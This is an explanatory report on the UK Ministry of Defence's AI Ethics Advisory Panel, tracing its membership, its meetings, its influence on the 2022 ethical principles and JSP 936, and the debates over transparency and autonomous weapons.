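# The UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel: Origins, Work and Influence

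## What was the panel, and who sat on it?

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel was a group of outside experts and senior defence officials that advised the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) on the ethics of using artificial intelligence (AI). It had no power to make decisions. It first met on 1 March 2021, and its first task was to comment on drafts of the five ethical principles for military AI that the MOD published in June 2022. Its eleventh and last reported meeting was on 3 December 2025. In 2026, the MOD was reported to have replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group.

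The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) wants to use AI for work ranging from office administration to sorting intelligence to battlefield systems. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the MOD policy paper that made the panel public, sets out concerns about these uses. Biased training data can harm some groups more than others. Some systems behave unpredictably in surroundings they were not built for. And when a commander acts on a machine's recommendation, it may be hard to tell who is responsible for the result.

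### Origins

Chris Moore-Bick, the MOD's head of defence science and technology policy, explained the background at the first meeting. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021), the minutes of that day, he traced the work to the National Security Capability Review of 2018, in which the government had identified the rapid growth of AI and autonomy as a major strategic issue for defence. The ethical side of the response fell to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), a policy team in Moore-Bick's part of the ministry. The DAU took on a partner from outside the MOD, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that promotes trustworthy uses of data and AI. By March 2021 the MOD had spent over a year consulting more than 120 people from more than 80 organisations in defence, academia, industry and civil society. (The MOD and the CDEI both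 gave the figure as "over 100" when they described the consultation in 2022.)

*Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), describes workshops in which academics, engineers and defence officials invented future scenarios for military AI and discussed how a government should respond to them. The CDEI also wanted critics of defence in the consultation. This research led to plans for a set of principles, an outside panel to scrutinise the MOD's position, and work to put the principles into practice across the ministry. The CDEI says it helped create the panel. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, then the MOD's Permanent Secretary (its most senior civil servant), told the members at their first meeting that he intended the panel to be permanent. By then the DAU had draft principles to show them, so the members started from the ministry's text.

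The CDEI stayed involved. At the second meeting, its staff presented a paper on the main ethical risks and on how each principle would apply to particular uses, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) for 26 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) for 15 September record that the CDEI's director, Felicity Burch, attended the sixth meeting, where the CDEI reported on workshops it had held with three MOD teams building AI systems. By January 2024 the CDEI had been renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and the MOD expected its staff at meetings only "as required".

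The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research agency, supplied research and tools, briefed the panel, and commissioned work from two of its external members. One of them, Mariarosaria Taddeo, studied how to interpret ethical principles in practice and presented her study in April 2023. In 2024 Dstl put out a tender for an AI ethics training tool, and a King's College London team under the other member, David Whetham, won the contract. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) for 26 September cover that contract and a toolkit Dstl developed for project teams to assess ethical risks.

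### Terms of reference

The *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel Terms of Reference* stated that the panel was to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on all the principles, policies and frameworks related to ethical AI in defence. The panel would have no decision-making authority and would not be a formal board within the MOD's governance structures.

Officials could bypass the panel more easily than a formal board that had to approve their proposals. The terms did not oblige them to bring projects to the panel, wait for its opinion or reply to what its members said. The MOD did promise to send out papers at least 48 hours before a formal meeting and to show members relevant documents before publication.

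The panel's members advised its chair, the Permanent Secretary, who in turn advised ministers. The terms made him responsible for convening the panel, for leading its discussions and, "ultimately, for advice to Ministers on AI ethics policy". No rule required him to pass on what the members had told him.

Outsiders could join only by invitation. The MOD asked them for an average of two hours a quarter, plus comments on drafts and the occasional extra meeting. It also wanted them to share their contacts. They had to disclose conflicts of interest before taking part, and the Permanent Secretary would decide whether a conflict ruled someone out. The terms contain no fixed period of office and no mention of pay. The DAU served as secretariat, briefing the chair and members before each session and keeping the minutes.

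External members could speak publicly about military AI in general. They could not disclose details of the panel's discussions beyond what the MOD had already released, or share the panel's papers without formal permission. A member who thought the MOD had ignored good advice could criticise its policy publicly but not reveal that advice.

It is unclear when the MOD wrote these terms, because the text is undated. The published file has 6 April 2020 in its name, almost eleven months before the first meeting, but the MOD's web page, *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, gives 2021 as the year the panel began. The dates could both be right if the file is a founding text from the consultation period. Its wording suggests that it is, since it refers to a panel that the MOD "will convene" and makes the Permanent Secretary its chair, an arrangement that lasted for a single meeting. Still,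 a file name is weak evidence, and 2021 is the safer date for the panel itself. The published text is out of date because it rules out publishing the minutes, which the MOD now posts on the same web page.

### The members

Fifteen people attended on 1 March 2021. Five came from the MOD, and ten were external members, meaning they were neither MOD officials nor serving UK officers.

Half of the external members were academics. Dapo Akande directed the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict. Peter Lee was professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth, and Whetham was professor of ethics and the military profession at King's College London. Taddeo was deputy director of the Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford. Gopal Ramchurn directed a research hub on trustworthy autonomous systems at the University of Southampton.

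Nick Colosimo and Darrell Jaya-Ratnam came from industry. Colosimo managed future capabilities at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Jaya-Ratnam ran the company DIEM Analytics. Tabitha Goldstaub had founded the technology company CognitionX and chaired the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government. Richard Moyes came from Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Merel Ekelhof, who attended in a personal capacity, was external to the MOD but worked in defence, as an exchange officer at the US Department of Defense's Joint AI Center. She had earlier led research on AI and autonomy at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

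The MOD says it chose its panellists for their expertise in AI development, AI ethics, military ethics and international law. At the first meeting, Goldstaub said the panel needed more military voices and more of the people who would use the systems. Lieutenant General Doug Chalmers, one of the MOD's representatives, answered that users should be more involved once the work moved from policy to implementation. The MOD later added a second general, but the members it listed in January 2024 still held senior posts, and none was there as an operator.

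The MOD's seats went with particular jobs, so their holders changed as people moved on.

| MOD post | March 2021 | June 2022 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Sir Stephen Lovegrove | Laurence Lee | Paul Lincoln |
| Chief Scientific Adviser | Dame Angela McLean | Dame Angela McLean | Vernon Gibson (interim) |
| Director General for Security Policy | Dominic Wilson | Dominic Wilson | Paul Wyatt |
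| Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff (Military Strategy and Operations) | Doug Chalmers | Roly Walker | Roly Walker |
| Head of strategy (a director, by 2024 a director general) | Kata Escott | Polly Scully | Alison Stevenson |
| Deputy Commander, Strategic Command | no seat | no seat | Tom Copinger-Symes |

The panel still had fifteen members in January 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel Members* (2024), which is current to that month, lists nine external members and six from the MOD. All nine external members had been on the panel at the start, but none of the six officials and officers had. After three years, the people who remembered the panel's early debates were mostly the external members and Moore-Bick, who was never listed as a member but attended all eleven meetings as a supporting official.

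Akande was the only external member to leave. He attended the first two meetings and sent apologies for the next two, the latter in July 2022. From April 2023 the minutes omit him even from the list of absentees, without explanation. He was the only external member whose post had law in its title. The legal advisers who attended several later meetings were the MOD's own.

Members' attendance varied. Peter Lee and Taddeo attended every meeting, while Goldstaub is listed as present at only two, the first and the ninth. Six of the original ten outside members attended the December 2025 meeting: Colosimo, Ekelhof, Jaya-Ratnam, Lee, Moyes and Taddeo.

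### The chairs

Lovegrove chaired one meeting. He told the members on 1 March 2021 that he would soon leave to become National Security Adviser, and Wilson stood in for him later that month. Laurence Lee, the Second Permanent Secretary, who ranked just below the Permanent Secretary, took over as chair at the third meeting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) for 7 October show him introducing himself as the overall lead for AI ethics policy in the MOD. He also chaired the fourth meeting, in July 2022.

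Damian Parmenter, a director general, chaired the fifth meeting, in April 2023. Lincoln, the next Second Permanent Secretary to chair the panel, led the sixth to the tenth. The record of the eighth is slightly unclear, because the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) for 24 May record the Second Permanent Secretary welcoming the members but do not list Lincoln as attending. In total, Second Permanent Secretaries chaired seven of the eleven meetings.

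It became unclear who would chair the panel in 2025, when the MOD reorganised itself under a programme called Defence Reform. Tim Dafforn, the Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired the eleventh meeting in place of the Director General for Transformation. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), officials told members at that meeting that the MOD had yet to confirm a future chair. The panel had begun less than five years earlier under the ministry's top civil servant, who is two grades above a Director General.

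### In what sense it was independent

The panel's external members were more independent than the panel itself. They worked outside the MOD, could raise their own topics, and could tell officials that a draft was wrong. But the panel belonged to the department, which wrote its terms, picked its members, supplied its chair and secretariat, and decided how much to tell the public about its discussions. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, called it a "hybrid panel" while questioning Taddeo before a House of Lords committee, as the campaign group Drone Wars UK reported in *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023).

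Members discussed the panel's future in July 2022, a few weeks after the MOD had published the principles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022) record a broad consensus to remain "a community of expertise" rather than take on formal policy-making powers, because this protected the independence of the panel and its members and allowed open discussion. Members also noted that formal powers would require them to declare interests in companies, although the terms of reference already asked them to disclose conflicts.

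Peter Lee returned to the subject in April 2023. He argued that any annual report should include dissenting views, which would make it look less uniform but more credible, and that members should not be held accountable for what the department did. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) for 19 April record that Parmenter, who was chairing, agreed and supported the panel's role as an "independent, critical friend". That description seems fair for Lee and his colleagues, but it is harder to apply to the panel as a whole, because for most of its existence the official who chaired it was also responsible for the policy under scrutiny.

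Panel members and the MOD also discussed a body with more authority. In October 2021 members asked whether the MOD could set up an independent board to check that defence projects followed the principles. Taddeo later outlined an ethics board that would weigh how far a use of AI could fall short of ethical requirements, depending on the size of the risk. Moore-Bick told the seventh meeting that the MOD was considering what it could learn from her paper. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) for 25 January describe her board as having "greater decision-making powers than this panel currently has".

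## What did the panel change in the 2022 policy?

The panel influenced the wording of the five principles, and the MOD named the members in the published policy, as the panel had asked. But the policy does not include the bigger changes members suggested, such as a separate principle on human control and an independent body to check projects. According to the MOD, the panel had no part in the department's policy on autonomous weapons.

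It is hard to be more exact, because the minutes give only the names of the draft principles, the DAU's questions about them and the members' comments, some of which the MOD blacked out. They rarely give the reason for a change. A member's comment from March 2021 that matches the text of June 2022 may have led to the change, but the CDEI also helped to write the principles, and the MOD consulted more than 100 other people. Researchers outside the panel also saw drafts of the accompanying strategy. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues recall in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* that they gave feedback on parts of it, and they list several published commitments that reflect their recommendations.

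### The five principles

A DAU official presented five draft principles at the panel's first meeting, on 1 March 2021. The MOD published five in June 2022, two of them under new names.

| Draft, March 2021 | Published, June 2022 | What the published principle requires |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Human-centricity | Assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, throughout its life |
| Accountability | Responsibility | Establish which humans are responsible and how they exercise control, so that someone is accountable for the outcome |
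| Explainability or understanding | Understanding | Make sure the relevant people understand a system and its outputs, and design it so that they can |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation | Act in advance to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended biases and harms |
| Reliability | Reliability | Show that systems are reliable, robust and secure |

Most of those who spoke about the draft humanity principle objected to it. Humanity is also a core principle of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, and the DAU asked members whether the draft differed enough from the legal principle. The UK Ministry of Defence's minutes of 1 March record that Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam found the draft unclear and too close to the law. Taddeo thought it uncontroversial, since any use of AI must be humane, and feared it would distract from the wide range of uses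 the principles had to cover. Ekelhof wanted it to include military necessity but avoid the language of humanitarian law. Dame Angela McLean, the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser, said that the phrase "where reasonably possible" covered too many outcomes. Akande did not mind an overlap with the law, as long as the MOD did not end up with a lower standard than the law alone set.

The published text meets several of these objections. It goes beyond calling for humane AI by giving officials the task of assessing AI's effects on people. McLean's phrase no longer appears, although the MOD still promises only to make the effects "as positive as possible". The preamble states that the principles do not affect or supersede existing legal obligations, which was Akande's condition.

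The addition of military necessity is the easiest change to trace. Ekelhof asked for it on 1 March, and the draft referred to it by the second meeting, on 26 March. Members then discussed rewording the references, because the concept is central to humanitarian law and might cause the confusion she had wanted to avoid. The MOD kept military necessity in. Members also discussed including environmental damage, which the published principle mentions. The minutes of 26 March still call this the humanity principle, so the new name came later.

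Members mainly complained that the accountability draft ran separate ideas together. Taddeo said that responsibility and accountability were different, and that moral responsibility should underpin accountability. She later warned the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that an officer might have to take responsibility for a system that he or she neither controlled nor understood. Moyes wanted to separate accountability from control. Someone whom the minutes do not identify suggested that meaningful control was complex enough to have its own principle. Ekelhof agreed, but doubted that control was relevant beyond weapons, since other tools already involved a lot of delegation and automation.

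In the published principle, human responsibility comes first and accountability follows from it, as Taddeo had asked. She may well have caused the change, but it may instead reflect NATO's AI strategy of October 2021, which emphasised "lawfulness, responsibility and accountability", as Lord Browne pointed out in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* (2021). The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation says the British principles were meant to harmonise with allies' approaches.

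Control did not get its own principle and is still covered, with responsibility and accountability, in the main sentence of the responsibility principle. Under the firmer explanation below it, the officer or official in charge of a system should not accept the system unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. Another unattributed suggestion was to mention transparency under the responsibility principle, as a way of tracing responsibility. The MOD instead mentions transparency under understanding, and limits it by the needs of national security.

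The DAU had not settled on a name for the third draft principle, and asked whether "explainability" or "understanding" was the stricter standard. Explainability is about whether anyone can explain how a system reached its output, while understanding is about what the people who work with it know. The MOD chose understanding, but the minutes do not show why. The ministry blacked out Colosimo's comment, and Moyes, who made the only other comment, wanted more detail on the level of understanding needed for different uses. The published text lists things a person may need to know, such as a system's limits, the surroundings it suits and the ways it can fail, but does not match them to particular uses.

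Moyes thought the draft principle on bias and harm defined harm too narrowly. The published version covers invasions of privacy, environmental effects and unintended military harm, but it excludes harms "already accepted under existing ethical and legal frameworks", which seems to leave out the expected harm of a lawful attack. It therefore meets Moyes's objection only in part. Ramchurn thought the draft put too much weight on bias, since discriminatory results often came from badly managed data or poor training. This objection had less effect on the published text, which calls for careful management of data but still describes discriminatory outcomes as "of particular concern".

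Ekelhof complained more broadly that the drafts read as burdens on defence, when they should describe how to make AI effective and ethical. She suggested renaming this principle "equitable and safe", but the MOD kept the old name. Elsewhere in the policy, the MOD promises to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, but this is weak evidence of her influence because the ministry had its own reasons for wanting that.

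On reliability, the DAU asked whether to add safety or trust. Jaya-Ratnam advised leaving out trust because it was hard to measure and demonstrate. The published requirement includes neither, and the explanation mentions trust only as something personnel can build by understanding a system's performance. However, in a summary published the same day, the CDEI wrote that systems must be "demonstrably safe, reliable, robust and secure". The CDEI's summaries of the other four principles match the MOD's text word for word, so this one may come from a different draft.

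Some comments applied to all five principles. Ekelhof wanted them to cover the whole life of a system, and they do, but the CDEI's own research had suggested the same. Colosimo wanted thresholds for acceptable failure, weighed against military need. The MOD says projects should set performance thresholds but does not suggest any. Moyes asked the ministry to make clear when it meant weapons and when it meant AI in general. Lovegrove, the ministry's top official, who was chairing, wanted a clear taxonomy showing which principles affected systems that use physical force. He left the MOD soon afterwards, and the published principles contain no such taxonomy. They apply to everything "from battlespace to back office".

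### The second and third meetings

The MOD's minutes of the panel's second meeting, on 26 March 2021, are good evidence that the ministry used the panel's advice. They describe the new drafts as an updated set based on the panel's previous feedback, but do not list the changes.

Members then discussed a CDEI paper that applied the principles to examples of military AI. They asked whether existing rules on procurement and research already dealt with the problems in the examples, and whether the paper focused too much on the operation of systems and too little on their design. They also considered turning the principles into checklists for procurement and work with industry. The 2022 policy contains no checklists, and Peter Lee suggested checklists for practitioners at the first meeting after its publication. The MOD published its detailed rules, JSP 936, in 2024.

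Wilson, the acting chair, added a discussion of whether the principles might restrict the armed forces' freedom of action. The MOD blacked out two of the four points in the minutes. One of the remaining two was a distinction between "hard ethics", which underpins law, and "soft ethics", which underpins norms and decision-making. The published principles resemble soft ethics, because the MOD presents them as guidance on top of its legal duties. However, the MOD might have written them that way without this discussion.

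The panel was due to meet again on 5 July 2021 but did not meet until 7 October. Members had sent written comments in the meantime. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's minutes of the October meeting, a DAU official told members that their comments had led to "minor wording changes". This is the most direct statement in the minutes that the panel caused a change to the principles, but it also suggests that the text was nearly settled.

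Members said that the MOD should be open about the panel's role and publish their names in the policy. The DAU agreed, and the published policy lists all fifteen members. Officials had told the panel in March that the membership would be disclosed at some point, so the request affected when the names were published more than whether they would be.

Moore-Bick told the October meeting that the MOD should be open to outsiders when putting the principles into practice, cover the whole life of each system and adapt its approach to the context. The published policy makes the same three commitments, so the ministry seems to have settled them before the panel discussed them.

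The policy does not create the independent board that members had asked about in October. Under it, the Second Permanent Secretary is responsible for overseeing the ethical framework, and each of the MOD's main budget-holding organisations will have an officer accountable for putting the principles into practice. The policy provides for independent safety checks and independent technical advice, but not for independent checks on ethics.

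### The delay

In October 2021, the MOD planned to publish its ethics paper, then called *Approaches to Safe and Responsible AI*, in the week of 18 October and the Defence AI Strategy by the end of the year. Both came out on 15 June 2022. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) gives October 2021 as the planned date for the strategy, but the minutes give that date for the ethics paper.

The strategy was already late. It had been expected in May 2021, according to The House's *Government must resolve AI ethical issues in the Integrated Review*, an article written after the government's defence and foreign policy review that March. On 1 November, Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, told the Lords that she had heard it would come out in the autumn and had pointed out that the autumn was nearly over. In January 2022 she wrote that it was in the final stages of review and would appear in the spring,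 according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2022). She did not explain the delay in either answer.

The panel had agreed to meet early in 2022 but did not meet again until after publication, so officials had eight months to revise the text without a panel meeting. They may have consulted members informally, as Wilson had said they might, but there would be no minutes of those conversations.

### What the MOD said about the panel

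The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is mainly a plan for adopting AI quickly. Its four aims are to prepare the organisation for AI, to use it "at pace and scale", to strengthen the British defence AI sector, and to influence how AI develops around the world. In a statement to Parliament, a minister said the MOD published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* alongside the strategy because getting the ethics of military AI right was particularly important.

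The strategy credits the Ministry of Defence's collaboration with the CDEI when it introduces the principles, but does not mention the panel there. The ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* says the panel "played a crucial role supporting the development of the Principles".

Taddeo gave the Lords committee a more modest account in April 2023. She said the panel had so far only received drafts and given feedback. She described her own feedback as very specific, about using some words rather than others, and said the MOD had taken the feedback very seriously. Her description fits the minutes better than "crucial" does, although at the first meeting members also questioned how the MOD had divided up the principles.

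The policy lists the panel's members as advisers, but there is no record that they endorsed the final text. They discussed it on 5 July 2022, three weeks after publication. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) minutes record that defence suppliers had received the launch well but that few people outside defence knew about it. Members asked how the MOD would put the principles into practice. One felt that the UK's position on lethal autonomous weapons was cautious and therefore not world-leading.

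### The policy on autonomous weapons

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* has an annex on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement in each decision. The MOD states there that the panel did not help create its policy on these weapons or on AI safety. Lord Browne told Taddeo that this seemed to contradict the panel's role of advising on safe and responsible AI. She disagreed, saying that the MOD had set up the panel to advise on the principles and that leaving out autonomous weapons had stopped that subject from taking over the discussion.

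Taddeo also said the panel "did not talk about autonomous weapons systems". That may be true of the policy itself, but the subject came up in October 2021, when the DAU agreed to review whether the ethics paper should include material on these weapons. The MOD blacked out part of the discussion, so it is unclear whether members wanted more of this material, less or none. Nothing in the minutes shows that they saw a draft of the annex.

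The MOD says in the annex that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Setting a weapon's limits in advance could be enough, so a person does not always have to supervise it as it operates. The MOD's example is a ship whose defences may need to fire at incoming hypersonic weapons faster than a human could react.

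The phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" probably did not come from the panel. The accountability draft of March 2021 referred to context-specific levels of human *control*. Goldie used the new phrase in the Lords on 1 November 2021, less than four weeks after the panel's third meeting. It first appears in the panel's minutes in July 2022, when members discussed the "subtle change of focus" it represented. They thought "bounded autonomy" would help manage concerns about systems that adapt.

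The wording matters because "involvement" could require less than "control". Someone who switches on a weapon is involved in what it does next, even if they cannot predict or stop it. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International objected to the policy's use of "involvement" when she gave evidence alongside Taddeo. The MOD's responsibility principle still requires "clearly defined means" of human control.

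On the day the annex came out, panel member Moyes (2022) posted the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign's first reaction on Article 36's website, in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*. The campaign welcomed the MOD's recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable, and approved of dropping an older definition of full autonomy that covered only machines able to understand "higher level command intent". But it complained that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". The campaign also objected that the policy does not mention human control over how long and over what area a weapon operates, or the need to understand what will trigger an attack. Nor does the policy specify whether machines may automatically fire on people.

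In September 2022, Goldie answered a parliamentary question about whether the MOD would explain the phrase to give officers practical guidance. She said that officials and military colleagues were "currently exploring processes" for delivering the policy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022).

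## What do the published minutes show?

After the MOD published its principles, the panel spent most of its time on how the ministry should apply them. Officials briefed members on AI projects, a new rulebook and a method of assessing ethical risks. The minutes record many comments on these but seldom what officials did in response.

### How the minutes became public

The Ministry of Defence's terms of reference for the panel ruled out publishing the minutes, but people could request them under freedom of information law. Drone Wars UK did so, and in August 2023 posted the terms and the minutes of the first five meetings on its website.

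The campaign group complained that the MOD was preparing ethical guidance "at a snail's pace" while racing to develop military AI. It also thought senior officials were losing interest, since they had passed the chair to subordinates and let the timetable slip. The first complaint is well supported, because the MOD did not issue its detailed rules until 2024. The second fits the first five meetings better than the next five, when the panel met about every four months under the Second Permanent Secretary.

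External members also wanted more openness. Taddeo told the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems that this came up "whenever we meet". On 15 September 2023, the MOD told the panel that it wanted to publish minutes. Two months later James Cartlidge, a defence minister, wrote to the committee's chair (*Letter from James Cartlidge MP Minister of State for Defence Procurement*, 2023). According to a summary in the panel's minutes of 25 January (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, 2024), he said that the ministry was exploring ways to publicise the panel's work, including by publishing its minutes.

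The Lords committee reported in December 2023 that it had not found transparency to be central to the government's approach. It asked for the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, as well as an annual transparency report. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the Ministry of Defence promised the terms, membership and minutes, but not the agendas. On 19 April 2024 the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, announced that the MOD had just published the minutes of "all six previous advisory panel meetings" (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024), although the panel had by then met seven times.

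The MOD changed its mind before the committee's report, but only after giving evidence to the committee and within weeks of the Drone Wars UK release. Outside pressure probably mattered, because members had been calling for openness about the panel since 2021.

### The redactions and the missing annual report

The MOD blacked out parts of the minutes of all five meetings held before September 2023. It removed only a few comments from the first meeting's minutes. In the July 2022 minutes, it removed the four points that opened the discussion on applying the principles.

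The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) redacted the April 2023 minutes most heavily. It removed the title of a draft policy paper, almost all of the paper's summary, most of Taddeo's presentation, and everything that Colosimo, Taddeo and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes said in the discussion afterwards. The official release did not fill the gaps that Drone Wars UK had found in its own copies. The surviving comments include Jaya-Ratnam's point that people could use a system unethically even if it met every safety requirement, and Moyes's view that there was no "distinct sense of a clear direction going forward".

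The minutes of the first meeting gave the speaker's initials for most comments. The later minutes have no blacked-out passages, but they rarely name the speaker, so readers usually cannot tell whether a point came from a campaigner, an arms company's engineer or an MOD official.

The plan for an annual transparency report seems to have lapsed. In September 2023 the panel and the MOD agreed to work towards one that would capture "the breadth of panel discussions". By January 2024 it was one of several options, and the minutes do not mention it again. In October 2025 the MOD published a different report, on the work of its Responsible AI Senior Officers, which has one paragraph about the panel.

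The terms of reference also included a promise to publish members' conflicts of interest. In May 2024, more than three years after the first meeting, the DAU said it would contact members to compile them. The UK Ministry of Defence's web page for the panel includes its terms, membership and minutes, but no register of interests.

### How often the panel met

The panel's eleven meetings were 5.7 months apart on average. At the first meeting, Moore-Bick said the panel would meet frequently at first and then quarterly, which would have meant about 20 meetings by December 2025. The terms of reference, however, set a maximum of one formal meeting a quarter.

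| Meeting | Date | Months since the last | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March 2021 | – | Draft principles |
| 2 | 26 March 2021 | 0.8 | Revised principles |
| 3 | 7 October 2021 | 6.4 | Applying the principles |
| 4 | 5 July 2022 | 8.9 | Reactions to the policy, the panel's future |
| 5 | 19 April 2023 | 9.5 | A draft policy paper, Taddeo's research |
| 6 | 15 September 2023 | 4.9 | Three AI projects |
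| 7 | 25 January 2024 | 4.3 | Battlefield triage |
| 8 | 24 May 2024 | 3.9 | JSP 936, urgent purchases |
| 9 | 26 September 2024 | 4.1 | Ethics training, risk assessment toolkit |
| 10 | 19 February 2025 | 4.8 | Agentic AI |
| 11 | 3 December 2025 | 9.4 | Policy refresh, AI in targeting |

The panel held its third meeting in October 2021, although the March 2021 minutes give the date as 5 July 2021. It held the fourth on 5 July 2022. The April 2023 minutes describe that month's meeting as the fifth, so no meeting seems to be missing.

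The minutes give start and finish times for five meetings. Four were scheduled for two hours and the most recent for 90 minutes. If the others were similar, the panel met for little more than 20 hours in almost five years. In December 2025 members told the MOD that it could make more time for the panel by holding meetings more often. The DAU agreed to draw up a plan for regular meetings, but there is no record of a later meeting.

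### Learning from projects

At the sixth meeting, the CDEI reported on its workshops with three MOD teams. One worked on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and another on command and control. The third was exploring whether AI could predict the redeployment of service personnel. All three said they were using AI to help people make better decisions, without replacing human decision-making.

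The CDEI found that the teams took ethical risks seriously and that existing MOD processes already covered some of the principles well. According to the Ministry of Defence minutes, it recommended more guidance on when and how to consider ethics, standard documents describing models and datasets, and attention to the principles when dealing with suppliers. The findings are weak evidence of how well the teams followed the principles, because the teams were describing their own work and the minutes don't mention an audit.

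Members thought workshops could build the right culture and guard against "ethics washing", which checklists alone might not do. They had disagreed about checklists in July 2022, when Peter Lee suggested them and Taddeo warned against being too prescriptive. Members also wanted someone to keep track of a system's risks when it passed from its developers to its users.

Lee presented his own project in January 2024. His team, drawn from four universities, was developing a drone-based system called ATRACT to help frontline medics decide which casualties to treat first in the ten minutes after an injury. The three-year project had public research funding and was only a proof of concept. The team completed an ethics checklist at regular intervals and submitted statements on the issues it raised.

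The discussion showed how hard it could be to keep a medic in control. A medic under pressure might follow the machine's advice too readily, or receive more information than they could use. The drones might also lose communications or have to fly in contested airspace. Participants also raised international humanitarian law because it affects whom medics may treat first. The DAU planned to add lessons from ATRACT to a collection of case studies.

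### JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to all MOD staff, from researchers to users. It covers systems such as software that recognises objects in surveillance images, language models used in personnel work, and tools that suggest courses of action. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office software.

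A project team must identify everyone its system could affect, including the targets of military action, and assess the effects on each group. The team must set out who is responsible and where people exercise control, check for harmful bias, and define the conditions in which the system should work. It must set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with stronger evidence where the risk of failure is greater.

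The team must assess ethical risks at the start and again if the project changes materially. It rates the likelihood and impact of the risks that would remain after safeguards, and the rating determines who must approve the project. A project may have to go to ministers on ethical grounds even if it would otherwise fall below the threshold for their approval. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the MOD must safely halt development or use until it can manage the risk.

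Each of the MOD's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its board must also send the Second Permanent Secretary, usually the panel's chair, an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. Large or ethically risky projects "should" have an ethics manager and an independent way to check ethics. This goes further than the 2022 policy, but "should" is weaker than the "must" used for the annual statements.

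How much of this the panel influenced is unclear, because the minutes never show members discussing a draft called JSP 936. The paper they saw in April 2023 may have been an early version. Moore-Bick said it described "an idealised end state". In September, officials said they had used the panel's feedback to revise the items from the April meeting. In January 2024, Lincoln told members that the MOD had been developing JSP 936 over the previous year.

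By 24 May 2024 the MOD had issued the rules internally. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024) minutes for that day show officials asking for advice on implementing them "rather than taking feedback on the text". The MOD released the public version in November, 29 months after the principles.

At least one rule matches an earlier comment by members. When a system is handed over, the Senior Officer giving it up must make sure that the receiving organisation has established who is accountable for it. Members had raised the risks of such handovers in September 2023. Their comment may have prompted the rule, but the 2022 policy had already committed the MOD to covering the whole life of each system.

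At the May meeting, the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys and supports the Navy's submarines, described their early work on the rules. The Army was setting up an AI centre to help its Senior Officer oversee risks. The submarine agency wanted to fit AI into its existing safety procedures and repeated the government's commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Participants warned against turning ethical risk assessments into a box-ticking exercise. They also suggested that suppliers build in a "dial" that let users adjust the level of human involvement.

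### Speed against assurance

At the same meeting, the panel discussed urgent capability requirements, the MOD's fast-track process for buying equipment that operations need quickly. Officials expected AI systems to come through this process at some point, given the war in Ukraine and the spread of AI technology. They asked how to adapt the MOD's checks without slowing operations. Five of the nine external members attended. Moyes, Ekelhof, Whetham and Goldstaub had declined, and the post of Chief Scientific Adviser was vacant.

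One participant argued that a small island nation needed agile procurement and that the urgent process was a useful blueprint. Others stressed that testing had to be central and that some legal requirements could not change, however urgent the purchase.

The most developed argument concerned trust, which one participant saw as the product of reliability, explainability and predictability. Air travel has enough of all three to be trusted. An urgent purchase leaves less time for testing, so the MOD has less evidence of how a system will behave and might have to compensate by making the system more explainable.

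This would be difficult for many AI systems. In JSP 936, the MOD accepts that it can be impossible to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system in terms people understand, so it treats testing as critical. The participant wanted instead to rely on explanation where testing was weak. An opaque system bought in a hurry could lack both adequate testing and a usable explanation. The participant's idea seems more promising for simpler systems whose workings people can inspect.

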